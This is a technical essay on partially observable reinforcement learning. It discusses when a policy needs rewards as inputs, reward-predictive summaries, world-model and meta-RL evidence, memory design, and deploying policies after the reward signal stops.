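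The "only if" half of the condition requires the reachable beliefs to span all the states. Baisero and Amato's proof assumes only that every state is reachable, which isn't quite enough. On the two-armed machine with no lamp and no reward input, the agent's belief stays at one half for each arm. Always predicting 0.5 therefore gives the correct expected reward for every pull, even though the reward columns lie outside the span. The "only if" half does hold for the delivery robot, because for each state it can reach a belief that gives that state probability one.

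When the condition fails, the least-squares approximation is $W = U^{+}R$, where $U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U$. For the delivery robot, this spreads the reward evenly over the two house states, turning $(1,0,0)$ into $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. This error is enough to change the best policy. Under the true rewards, the best policy is to wait, drive, drive and repeat, which earns 1 every three moves. Under the approximate rewards, that cycle earns only ½ every three moves, while waiting at the house earns ½ on every move. A planner that uses the approximate rewards therefore keeps the robot at the house, where it delivers one parcel and earns no further true reward.

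A robot that remembers whether it has waited at the house since its last visit to the depot knows whether it has a parcel, so the conditional entropy of the reward given its history is zero. The summary of the history lost this information because carrying a parcel doesn't affect future observations.

### The load/unload study

Baisero and Amato studied the same kind of failure in load/unload, an established test problem. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns 1 for picking up a load at one end when it has none, and 1 for dropping a load at the other end. It observes whether it is at one end, the other end or in between, but not whether it has a load. The problem has ten states but only five core tests, and the PSR merges the loaded and unloaded versions of each cell. The approximate rewards give ½ for being at either end, loaded or not. The optimal policy for these rewards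 goes to one end and stays there, while the optimal policy for the true rewards shuttles back and forth.

Baisero and Amato then checked the accuracy condition on 63 POMDPs, 60 of them from a public repository of classic problems. It failed in 8 of the 63, or about 13%. Two of the eight, load/unload and heaven/hell, came from outside the repository, so the condition failed in 6 of the repository's 60. Exact planning was feasible for six of the eight, and for each of these they ran policies for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and scored them with the true rewards. "Reward error" is the largest error in the approximate rewards as a fraction of the largest true reward.

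| Problem | Reward error | Random policy | Optimal policy | Policy planned with approximate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| line4-2goals | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 0.50 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| paint | 1.33 | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| parr | 0.50 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| stand-tiger | 0.65 | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 |

In load/unload, the approximate rewards led to a policy that did worse than random actions. But when scored with the approximate rewards, that policy earned 9.1, while the truly optimal policy earned 2.6. A designer who checked only the planner's own estimate would not have seen the problem.

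Baisero and Amato describe the effect of approximate rewards as catastrophic, which fits four of the six problems. In parr, the planner lost only about 8% of the optimal return. In line4-2goals it lost nothing, even though the approximate rewards overstated the return tenfold, because every policy they tried earned the same. The size of the reward error also did not reliably predict the loss. Load/unload had the same reward error as parr, 0.50, but the planner lost 87% of the optimal return there. This is a good reason to measure returns as well as prediction errors.

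They extend the description so that it predicts rewards too. Each test gets a final action, and the model records the expected reward of that action along with the probability of reaching it. For the delivery robot, this adds the vector $(1,0,0)$ for "wait now and collect the reward", which separates the two house states. With the extended description, planning matched the optimal returns in all six problems, up to sampling noise. The policy still never observes a reward, because the designer builds the reward predictions into the model beforehand and the policy updates its summary from observations and actions.

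*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar standard for a good summary, calling a representation reward-predictive if it can be used to accurately predict expected rewards from any starting state under any sequence of actions. This is stricter than requiring accurate predictions of one policy's return. If the delivery robot always drives, its return is zero from every state, so a summary that merges the two house states predicts that return perfectly but is useless for finding a better policy.

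### Testing observations on real data

Most designers don't have the matrices $U$ and $R$, but they can usually collect episodes with the rewards recorded. They can then fit a reward model to these episodes and see how well it predicts the rewards.

The model's input should be the history with all rewards removed. To predict $r_{t+1}$, the model also needs the observation $o_{t+1}$ that arrives with the reward, because a lamp reading would appear there. A model that uses the history only up to $o_t$ and $a_t$ measures how well the agent can predict a reward in advance, not whether it can recognise one afterwards.

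For rewards with a few possible values, the natural score is the log loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the actual reward. On new data, the expected log loss cannot be lower than the conditional entropy, so subtracting the measured loss from $H(R)$ gives a conservative estimate of the mutual information, apart from sampling error. For the first pull with the noisy lamp, the best model gives probability 0.8 to whichever outcome the lamp indicates. Its loss is 0.72 bits, which gives the correct estimate of 0.28 bits. An overconfident model that gives probability 0.99 instead has a loss of 1.34 bits, worse than ignoring the lamp, although its best guess is right just as often. A poor score can therefore come from a bad or badly calibrated model, and the designer should try a better one before concluding that the observations carry little information about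 the reward. For continuous rewards, the designer can use the fraction of variance that the model explains in a similar way.

The test data should consist of whole episodes that the model did not train on. Steps from the same episode share a hidden state, so a random split of individual steps could let the model recognise an episode and recall its hidden state.

Held-out episodes from the same policy aren't enough either. Suppose the two-armed machine has no lamp and the data come from a policy with a reward input, which always wins from the second pull onwards. A reward model that always predicts 1 is right on 95% of pulls, both in these data and in new episodes from the same policy, but it is right only half the time on data from a policy that chooses arms at random. The logged actions can also leak information about the reward. If a policy stays after a win and switches after a loss, its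 next action reveals each reward, but that clue disappears once the policy no longer receives the reward. The second test set should therefore come from a different policy, preferably one that has only the inputs the designer intends to provide in use.

It helps to fit the reward model twice, once on the full history and once on the summary that the policy uses. If the model can predict the reward from the history but not from the summary, the observations are adequate and the summary has lost information about the reward, as with the delivery robot's parcel.

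The last step is to train policies with and without the reward input and compare their returns. Both need the same network size, memory and training budget. Each also needs several runs, because the difference in returns can easily be smaller than the variation between runs. If the designer also trains a policy with neither the reward input nor the sensor, the results give the fraction of the gain that the sensor captures, which was 82% for the noisy lamp.

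If the reward model predicts well and the policy gets the same return with or without the reward input, the designer can leave that input out. If prediction is poor but the returns still match, this suggests that the unpredictable part of the reward is noise or doesn't affect any decision. If prediction is good but the policy gets a lower return without the reward input, the policy isn't using information it already has, so its memory or training needs work. If prediction is poor and the return is also lower, the policy probably needs the reward or a better sensor. High average accuracy can be misleading, though, because a reward model that is right on 99% of steps may fail on the one step that shows which arm gives the reward.

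Passing the test means the policy does not need the reward as an input. The learner still needs rewards to train the policy, just as the reward model needed them for its own training. Learning without any reward requires further conditions on the feedback.

### Evidence from world models

World-model agents offer large-scale evidence on whether learning to predict observations also preserves the information that matters for reward. A world model is a learned simulator of the environment. In the Dreamer agents, it compresses each observation into a state, and a recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. The policy chooses actions based on this state. The world model does not take rewards as input, but it learns to predict them.

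One of Dreamer's tasks, collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, has an implicit reward by design. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward of 1 for first obtaining each of twelve items in an episode, with small adjustments for lost and restored health. The agent observes its health and the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode. It can work out the reward from successive observations, since it receives the reward for an item when that item's maximum count first rises above zero. The current inventory alone would not be enough, because an agent holding a log might have just earned the reward for it, or might have earned it earlier, used up the first log and picked up another.

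During training, Dreamer's compact state is shaped by errors in reconstructing the observation and predicting the reward, among others. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of these errors on 14 tasks in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. In one version of the agent, they prevented the reward and value errors from changing the compact state. The reward and value predictors still learned, but they had to use whatever the compact state already contained. In another version, they prevented the reconstruction error from changing the compact state. The learning curves showed that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The 2023 version of the paper adds that the reward and value errors further improved performance on some of the tasks.

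*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports a similar experiment with an earlier version of Dreamer on 55 Atari games. Its preferred measure divides each game's score by the human world record, caps the result at 1 and averages over the games. The full agent scored 0.25. It scored 0.24 when the reward errors were not used to train the representation, and 0.01 when the image errors were not used. Blocking the image errors lowered performance in 51 games and raised it in 3.

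The reward errors look more important when scores are averaged by the mean. Without them, the mean score relative to a professional player fell from 11.33 to 6.18, while the median barely changed, from 1.64 to 1.68. The drop in the mean is weak evidence of a broad effect, because a few games with enormous scores dominate it and removing an unrelated normalisation step lowered it about as much. Still, reconstruction can miss details that matter. The agent did comparatively badly at Video Pinball, and the paper suggests that this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. An error in that pixel hardly affects the reconstruction score, even though the game depends on where the ball is.

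An agent can preserve the necessary information without reconstructing images. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed reconstruction from Dreamer and trained it instead to predict its own compact encoding of the next observation. They tested it on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with a score that gives extra weight to unlocking new achievements. The original Dreamer scores 14.5%. Removing reconstruction without replacing it lowered the score to 3.2%, so predicting rewards did little to build a useful representation when rewards were sparse. The new prediction task raised the score to 16.2%, but it fell to 12.7% when reward-prediction errors could no longer shape the representation, so those errors accounted for about a fifth of the score. The evidence is limited to seven runs on one benchmark, in what Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) calls a "tiny paper" for a workshop.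 Despite its higher score, the new agent also collected less total reward than the original, 9.8 against 11.7.

All these experiments stopped rewards from shaping the representation, but the reward predictor and the critic still learned from rewards, so the results don't show that Dreamer could have learned its tasks without them. The benchmarks also tend to reward events that the agent can observe, such as picking up an item or hitting a target. In the delivery robot's task, the house and the depot look the same whether or not the robot has a parcel, so training the memory only to reconstruct these views would not teach it to keep track of the parcel. Training it to predict rewards as well would, even if the policy never receives a reward as an input.

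## Choosing the policy's inputs and memory

Reward prediction can train the delivery robot's memory to keep track of the parcel, but only if the memory receives the robot's actions as well as its location. The designer has to choose which signals to supply, what type of memory to use, how far back it should reach, and whether the policy and the value function share it.

### Which signals to feed

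The policy takes the current observation as input by default. It should also take the previous action if the meaning of an observation depends on that action. On the two-armed machine, for example, lamp readings are useless to a policy that doesn't know which arm it pulled. The policy can't always reconstruct its past actions, because most policies sample their actions and many learners add random moves for exploration. If the next observation already shows what the action did, the designer can leave the action out.

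A policy that receives the reward also needs the action that earned it. The input at step $t$ is therefore $o_t$, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_t$, with zeros for the missing action and reward at the first step. The reward belongs in the input only if the policy will still receive it once deployed and it adds information that the other inputs lack.

An end-of-episode flag is a 1 that marks the start of a new episode. It matters only if the memory continues from one episode to the next. For example, when a robot resting in cell 5 of the corridor restarts in cell 3, the flag distinguishes this restart from a move.

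Some designs add the current step number to the policy's inputs, because the best choice can depend on the time left. For example, trying an unfamiliar arm is worth more on the first of ten pulls than on the last. A network with memory could learn to count steps, but it's easier to provide the number.

### Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, fed signals of this kind to a recurrent neural network. Such a network carries a list of numbers, $m_t$, from one step to the next as its memory. (Many papers call this the network's hidden state, which has nothing to do with the hidden state of the environment.) With $d_t$ for the end-of-episode flag, the design of Duan and colleagues is

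$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_t, d_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t)$$

Training goes as follows:

1. The learner draws a task from a family of related tasks, such as a corridor with a particular live dock, and sets the memory to zero.
2. At each step, the network takes in the latest signals, updates its memory and picks an action.
3. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting state, but the memory carries over. The agent plays several episodes of the same task in this way.
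4. After the last episode, the memory goes back to zero for a new task. The learner adjusts $\theta$ to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

After training, the designer can freeze $\theta$, and the policy can still adapt to a new task because $m_t$ keeps changing. Wang and colleagues follow the same scheme when they reset the memory at the start of each "episode", because they use that word for everything that happens in one task.

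The corridor example shows why the memory has to carry over from one episode to the next. Suppose the coin flip picks the live dock once per task, the robot gets two episodes of eight moves, and there is no charging light. With the reward as an input, the robot averages 5 in the first episode. If it remembers which dock gave the reward, it drives straight there in the second episode and earns 7, for an average total of 12. If the designer clears the memory between episodes, the robot has to search again, and its average total drops to 10. Without the reward input, the average total is 7, because the robot never finds out which dock is live.

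The reward has to be an input here because the tasks differ in what they reward, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023). (This assumes that nothing else in the observation, such as a lamp, carries the same information.)

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the reward input. They trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits, each with its own payment probabilities and 100 pulls. With its weights frozen, the network did better on new bandits than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but worse than Gittins indices, a method that calculates the best arm to try next. Without the reward input but with all its other inputs, the network performed at chance on every bandit task, as the example of the two-armed machine without a lamp would suggest.

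Adding up the reward over all the episodes of a task also teaches the policy to explore. Suppose each episode is a single pull. One arm always pays 0.6, and the other pays either 1 every time or nothing, with equal probability, for the whole task. A learner that scores each episode separately will favour the sure 0.6, since the risky arm pays 0.5 on average. Over two episodes, however, a policy that tries the risky arm first and then takes whichever arm is better earns

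$$0.5 + \left(\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6\right) = 1.3$$

The sure arm earns 1.2 over the same two episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this exploration as an implicit result of the objective, so nobody has to program it. Beck and colleagues add that some designers encourage the policy to take more risks by leaving the first few episodes out of the total, so that low rewards during exploration don't reduce it.

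Duan and colleagues' learned policy performed nearly as well as hand-designed algorithms. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, their network earned 6.7 on average, about the same as the best alternative, while random pulls earned 5.0. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for Gittins indices. Memory size doesn't seem to explain this gap, because the same network matched the Gittins indices when trained to copy their choices, so the reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find a policy that the network could represent.

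In another experiment, the agent searched for a target in small mazes that it saw as images, with two episodes in each maze. Successful searches took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the policy was using information from the first episode. In some mazes, though, it lost track of the target and searched for it again.

### A comparison on 21 tasks

Many later papers used this kind of agent as a baseline and reported poor results. Ni and colleagues suspected that the implementations were at fault. They tuned recurrent agents on 21 environments from the benchmarks of six specialised methods, and report that these agents matched or beat those methods on 18. They picked the best settings for each benchmark using the same scores they report, with four runs per setting, so the result probably overstates the agents' performance a little.

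Their inputs varied with the type of problem. The table separates the signals they tried from the ones that worked best.

| Type of problem | Environments | Largest set of inputs tried | Best set overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-reinforcement learning | 6 | observation, action, reward, end flag | all four |
| Standard POMDP, with positions or velocities hidden | 8 | observation, action, reward | observation, action |
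| Robustness to changed physics | 3 | observation, action | observation |
| Generalisation to new physics | 2 | observation, action, reward | observation |
| Delayed reward | 2 | observation | observation |

The last column is not always evidence against using the reward as an input, because Ni and colleagues never tested that input on the robustness or delayed-reward tasks. Their best setting for Wind, a meta-reinforcement learning task, left the reward out. The hidden quantity in Wind is a constant push on the agent's position, which the agent can work out by comparing its moves with where it ends up.

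They also started from the best setting for each type of problem and changed one choice at a time. The next table shows the largest differences they found, so a typical change would have a smaller effect. Higher scores are better.

| Change | Environment | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Add past rewards to the inputs | Walker, velocities hidden | 981.6 to 1345.0 |
| Train with SAC instead of TD3 | Ant, velocities hidden | 310.7 to 2123.5 |
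| Use a GRU instead of an LSTM | Walker, changed physics | 765.9 to 931.3 |
| Lengthen the context from 64 steps to 400 | Cheetah, hidden target speed | −85.2 to −74.6 |
| Shorten the context from 64 steps to 5 | Hopper, new physics | 0.292 to 0.415 |
| Shorten the context from 64 steps to 5 | Walker, positions hidden | 121.4 to 264.3 |

(SAC and TD3 are learning algorithms, and the LSTM and GRU are types of recurrent memory.)

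When the velocities of Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, were hidden, giving the policy past rewards raised the return by 37%. Ni and colleagues suggest that the reward helps reveal the speed of the robot's body, which is plausible if the reward depends on forward progress. They also point out that a policy can infer a hidden velocity from successive positions. If it can do so here, the reward added no new information but made the speed easier to infer. A redundant reward input can therefore help training even when it cannot raise the best achievable value.

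The size of the gain is uncertain because runs without the reward had a standard deviation of 339, almost as large as the improvement of 363. Ni and colleagues report gains from past rewards on other tasks with hidden velocities, but the setting that did best across all eight standard POMDP tasks had no reward input. Changing the learning algorithm had the largest effect in the table, so when a policy performs badly, its inputs may not be the cause.

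### Types of memory

The LSTM and GRU both use learned gates to control how much of the old memory is kept at each update. Ni and colleagues found little difference between them overall. They didn't test the two main alternatives, transformers and state-space models.

A recurrent network does the same amount of computation at every step, but it retains information from early in the episode only if every later update preserves it. A transformer keeps a window of past steps and has direct access to each one, as *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. Information in the window doesn't fade, but the computation needed to process the window grows with the square of its length. A language model's context window is a memory of this kind, and a designer can write rewards into it as text. State-space models keep a running summary,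 as recurrent networks do, but usually update it in a simpler way that reduces the computation needed for long sequences.

Recent papers disagree about which memory architecture is best. *RLBenchNet* (2025) describes recurrent networks as dependable for short-term memory, transformers as strongest on long and complex tasks, and the state-space model Mamba as the best compromise between speed and performance. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the impact of transformers in reinforcement learning modest and gives a theoretical argument for recurrent memories with linear updates.

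*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compares a GRU, a transformer and a state-space model with equally large memories on a simulated walker with flickering observations. The method trains a forward model and a backward model together. Training collapsed when neither model used a GRU, although the other memories worked reasonably well when used in only one of the models. This result applies mainly to this method and is weak evidence for ranking the memories in general.

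Memory and credit assignment are different problems, and a longer memory won't help if the learner never finds out what to remember. In Key-to-Door, one of the 21 tasks, an agent can pick up a key and use it much later to open a door for a bonus. The policy may need to remember whether it has the key, while the learner has to discover that picking it up led to the bonus. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), a 2023 study found that transformers helped with remembering but failed to assign credit to past actions correctly.

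A policy with a reward input may also have to replace old information. If a dock that used to give reward breaks down, the agent's memory of that reward becomes misleading. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most research on memory architectures has focused on retaining information rather than updating it. Rankings of these architectures may also depend on how the agent explores. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks kept the training signal fixed, so they did not measure how an exploration bonus changes the performance gaps between architectures.

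The 2022 advice to start with a well-tuned GRU or LSTM still seems reasonable. A transformer or state-space model is worth trying if the policy fails to use information from many steps earlier, but the published evidence is too mixed to choose one without testing it on the task.

### How long a context

In the experiments by Ni and colleagues, the context length is the number of consecutive steps in each training sequence. A recurrent policy can carry memory for longer than this when it is run, but it isn't directly trained to do so. A transformer with a fixed window can't use anything from before the window.

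A useful starting point for choosing the memory length is the oldest information that could change the next action. The delivery robot needs to remember what it has done since its last visit to the depot. A policy that is missing only velocity may need just two successive positions. Ni and colleagues recommend starting with a medium length, such as 64 steps, but their results show that the best length is hard to predict just from what the policy needs to remember.

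In the Cheetah task, a simulated running robot has to match a target speed $v^*$ that it cannot observe, although it does observe its own speed $v$. The reward is

$$r = -|v - v^*| - 0.05\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

The policy has access to its action $a$, so it can correct the reward for the last term. If the corrected reward is −1 at a speed of 2, the target must be 1 or 3. If it is then −0.5 at a speed of 2.5, the target must be 3. Two rewards are enough to identify the target, so missing information can't explain why a context of 400 steps did better than one of 64. The improvement of 10.6 was also slightly smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 11.1, so it may be partly luck.

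In Walker with hidden positions, a context of 5 steps did better than one of 64. A policy could in principle learn more about positions by adding up velocities over more steps, so the shorter context probably did better because it made training easier. A shorter context is worth trying even when a longer one contains useful information.

### Memories that need no training

Sometimes a designer can write down a good summary of the history and doesn't need a network to learn one. For the two-armed machine with the 80% lamp, a single number is enough. Let $n$ be the number of readings that favour the left arm minus the number that favour the right. Each reading multiplies or divides the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so

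$$P(\text{left arm pays} \mid h_t) = \frac{4^n}{1 + 4^n}$$

A policy that receives $n$ needs no other memory to choose the best arm. Running totals likewise replace other memory when the objective is a non-linear function of several rewards.

Tao, White and Machado (2022), in *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs*, compared several summaries of this sort. Frame stacking supplies the last few observations exactly and forgets everything older. A decaying trace reaches further back but blurs events together:

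$$M_t = \lambda M_{t-1} + g(o_t, a_t)$$

Here $g$ picks out the event of interest, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. In one of their tasks, a fishing boat collects lobsters from two pots, which refill after a random time. Suppose the boat finds a pot empty and sets its trace to 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the trace falls to 0.35 after ten steps and works as a timer that helps the policy decide when to return. The boat can observe whether the pot at its location is full, so it doesn't need past rewards to set the timer.

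In two larger fishing tasks, Tao and colleagues used traces to record how long ago the boat had last observed each part of the map. The traces matched an LSTM on the simpler task and did slightly better on the other. Combining the traces with an LSTM raised returns considerably. The LSTM could in principle have learned to compute a decaying trace itself but apparently hadn't, so the extra input helped, as past rewards did in Walker.

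A designer with a model of the environment can also give the policy an approximate belief. A particle filter keeps many guesses about the hidden state, moves each one forward with the model, and gives more weight to guesses that fit the new observation. If the policy receives rewards when deployed, the filter can also use them to set the weights. Tao and colleagues found that agents with particle filters learned faster and reached higher returns than agents with an LSTM on two standard problems, navigation and finding good rocks with an unreliable sensor. The comparison was uneven because only the particle filter used a model of the environment.

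### The value function's memory and inputs

The value function, or critic, also needs a summary of the history. It can share the policy's encoder, the part of the network that produces the summary, or have its own. Ni and colleagues compared the two arrangements on two simple tasks, and the shared version failed to learn either. The training signals for the policy and the critic differed greatly in size, so the critic's signal may have dominated the updates to the shared encoder.

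Sharing sometimes helps. Duan and colleagues used separate networks for bandits and small MDPs but shared one in the mazes, where it made training more stable and improved the final policy. They suggest that the shared network learned better features. The second training signal may have helped because an image encoder has a lot to learn. Separate encoders are the safer default for learning algorithms like those Ni and colleagues used.

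A separate encoder also lets the critic receive signals that the policy can't. The critic is needed only during training, so these signals don't have to be available when the frozen policy runs. In a simulator, for example, the critic can receive the exact state. If the policy must adapt without receiving rewards after deployment, the designer can still give rewards to the critic during training.

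Suppose the critic supplies a baseline $b(h,z)$, where $h$ is the policy's history and $z$ is an extra signal that does not depend on the current action. Subtracting this baseline from the return does not change the policy's average update, because the subtracted part averages to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, b(h,z)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid h) = b(h,z)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = 0$$

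The last step uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to one.

The extra signal can make the updates much less noisy. If the random bonus in the two-armed machine runs from 10 to 80 in steps of 10, its standard deviation is about 23, while the arms' own rewards differ by only 1. A critic that receives the bonus can subtract it, so the learner can compare the arms without that noise.

The critic should receive the history as well as the state. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor with four moves left, it has a charging light, and the left dock is live. If it has already found that the right dock is dark, it goes left and earns 3. If it has only moved between cells 3 and 4, it doesn't know which dock is live and would earn nothing if it went right. The state is the same in both cases, so a critic that receives only the state assigns both the same value. If this critic is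 used only as a baseline, it doesn't change the average update. But many methods also use the critic to estimate future returns, and then its error can bias the policy against finding out which dock is live.

### Choosing inputs for a chemotherapy controller

Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, trained policies to choose drug doses for a simulated patient. The policy receives noisy readings of the tumour cells $T$, the immune cells and the drug concentration $B$, but no reading of the normal cells $N$. With a dose of $u_t$, the reward is

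$$r = \frac{N_t}{N_0} - \frac{T_t}{T_0} - u_t$$

There is an extra penalty if the episode ends because normal cells have fallen below 70% of their starting number.

Kiram and colleagues gave their main recurrent policy the past rewards, which reveal the hidden number of normal cells almost directly. Rearranging the reward formula gives $N_t/N_0 = r + T_t/T_0 + u_t$. If the dose was 0.3, the tumour is at 20% of its starting size and the reward was 0.4, the normal cells are at 90% of their starting number. An error of up to 5% in the tumour reading would change this result by at most one percentage point.

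With $N$ hidden, the recurrent policy scored 380.4, while a version of the same algorithm without memory scored −49.8. With all four quantities visible, they scored 388.8 and 367.7, so memory mattered much more when $N$ was hidden. But the recurrent policy also received past rewards as input, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of memory. Another recurrent agent, which used the PPO algorithm, scored 308.4. If it received no rewards as input, memory of the observations alone was very useful.

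If a clinic can't measure normal cells, it can't calculate the reward, so a policy for that clinic shouldn't take the reward as an input. The policy should receive the three readings and the previous dose. It doesn't need an end-of-episode flag if each patient has one course of treatment and its memory resets between patients.

The history still carries information about $N$. In the simulator, apart from random disturbances, normal cells follow

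$$\frac{dN}{dt} = gN(1 - qN) - cTN - k\left(1 - e^{-B}\right)N$$

where $g$, $q$, $c$ and $k$ are constants. A policy that knows the starting value of $N$ could keep track of it from the readings of $T$ and $B$. To see how long the memory must be, substitute $x = 1/N$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\,g - cT - k\left(1 - e^{-B}\right)\right]x + gq$$

If the bracket is positive, an error in the estimate of $x$ shrinks over time, and the policy does not need to remember the distant past. Large tumours and heavy doses can make the bracket negative, and then errors grow, so it is risky to start a context in the middle of heavy treatment.

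Kiram and colleagues trained on sequences of 32 steps and found that other lengths gave comparable results. Sequence length may matter more without the reward input, because a single recent reward gave their policy most of the information it needed about $N$. The designer should start with an LSTM or GRU and compare contexts of 32 steps, 64 steps and the whole treatment. The critic should have its own encoder and can receive the true value of $N$ during training.

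Two more runs would show how much the published score depended on rewards. One adds past rewards to the inputs of the designer's recurrent policy. The other removes the memory but supplies the latest dose and reward along with the current readings. If the policy without memory also scores close to 380, the published score is a poor guide to how well a recurrent policy would do in a clinic that can't calculate the reward.

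## Preparing a policy for the day the reward stops

Rewards are commonly available in training but not in use, as in the clinic that can't measure normal cells. Vamplew and Foale (2026) describe other cases in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. A robot that folds clothing or opens doors may act on camera images alone, while its reward comes from thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors or accelerometers. As with the dock meters, engineers can remove these instruments after training without affecting a frozen policy that never used them.

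A policy with a reward input can fail without any error message when the reward stops. In the corridor with the coin flip and no charging light, the robot averages 5 with a meter on each dock. If the manufacturer removes the meters and the software fills the missing input with zeros, the robot still drives right. It reads 0 in cell 5, which in training always meant a dead dock, so it crosses to the left. If it stays there, it earns 1 when the right dock is live and 3 when the left one is, for an average of 2. A policy trained without the meters picks one end and averages 3.5.

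Leaving out the reward input avoids this failure, but some objectives require the policy to know what it has already earned.

### Policies that need a running total

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each step gives a vector of rewards $\mathbf r$, with one number per objective. A utility function $u$ turns the totals into a single score. The designer has to decide whether to apply it to each episode or to the average over episodes:

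$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf r_t\right)\right], \qquad \text{SER} = u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf r_t\right]\right)$$

The expected scalarised return (ESR) suits tasks where each episode should be balanced, while the scalarised expected return (SER) suits tasks where only the long-run balance matters. The two are equal if the utility function $u$ is linear. If $u$ is nonlinear, the best action can depend on the rewards received so far.

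Vamplew and Foale give a two-step example in which the utility is the smaller of the two objectives' total rewards. At the start, the agent can *gamble*, which gives a reward of (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability. It then chooses between *first*, which gives (4,0), and *second*, which gives (0,4). (These names replace the paper's numbered action labels, which are inconsistent.) If the agent observes the first reward, it can choose the other objective next and finish with (4,4), a utility of 4. Otherwise, it chooses the same objective again half the time and finishes with (8,0) or (0,8), a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

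The current state is the same after either payment, so the policy needs the accrued reward as an extra input. Vamplew and Foale point out that it still needs this input after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. If the instruments that measure the reward fail, the policy can no longer work as trained, even if its cameras still work.

The problem in this example comes from applying the utility to each episode. Under SER, an agent that gambles and then picks *first* or *second* at random has expected totals of (4,4), so it scores 4 without observing any reward. (Other SER tasks can still require the accrued reward.)

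*AETDICE* (2026) presents a method for non-linear objectives that gives the policy the state, the rewards accrued so far and the time step. The method also replaces each reward with the change in utility it causes. In the example, a reward of (4,0) leaves the utility unchanged, and a further (0,4) raises it by 4. These changes add up to the final utility, so the objective becomes an ordinary sum. But the accrued rewards become part of the state, so hiding them from the policy makes the task a POMDP.

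The policy can sometimes track the reward totals without observing the rewards. In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, its past actions determine the totals. If all the reward comes on the last step, there is no total to track before then. A light that showed which objective the gamble had rewarded would also be enough.

### A reward model as a stand-in

Vamplew and Foale suggest using a reward model when the true reward isn't available after deployment. The model predicts the reward from the state, the action and the next state, and the policy's accrued reward is then the sum of these predictions. This model is easier to train than one that infers rewards from human preferences, because the designer can record transitions with their true rewards.

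Adding a *safe* option at the start, with a total of (3,3), shows the limits of this approach. The reward model predicts (2,2) for the gamble, the average of its two outcomes.

| How the designer trains and deploys the policy | First action | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards in training and in use | gamble | 4 |
| True rewards in training, reward model in use | gamble | 2 |
| Reward model in training and in use | safe | 3 |

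In the second case, the policy gambles because that was the best choice in training, but afterwards its input is (2,2) whichever objective was rewarded. The policy has never encountered this input, and no response to it could be right more than half the time. In the third case, the learner finds out that gambling doesn't work without the true reward and chooses the safe option.

The reward model fails here because the reward is random even when the state, action and next state are known. If those three determined the reward, a perfect model would reproduce it exactly and the policy would still earn 4. Designers can check this before deployment by measuring how well the model predicts rewards on new episodes.

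Vamplew and Foale recommend training the policy with the reward model instead of the true rewards if the rewards won't be available later. This is right for the policy's inputs, but it can go wrong if the learner also uses the model to score episodes under ESR. Suppose the step after the gamble always gives a reward of (2,2). The true totals are then (6,2) or (2,6), each with a utility of 2. The reward model predicts the average, (4,4), which hides the imbalance within each episode and has a utility of 4. A learner that scores episodes with the model would therefore choose the gamble over the safe option, which has a utility of 3, and actually get 2.

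The policy should therefore train with the inputs it will have after deployment, and the learner should score it with the true rewards for as long as they are available. For SER with random rewards, Vamplew and Foale recommend accumulating expected rewards even during training. The policy then already depends on a reward model, which it can keep using after deployment.

### Adapting to new dynamics without rewards

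A frozen policy can also stop working because the robot changes. If a wheel locks or a sensor drifts, actions that used to earn reward may no longer do so. A learner would normally use new rewards to correct the policy. Without them, the robot can still learn from its own movements how its body has changed, and if the goal hasn't changed since training, training with rewards can prepare it to respond. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, goes too far for this case when it concedes that "there is nothing to learn from" if reward is absent entirely.

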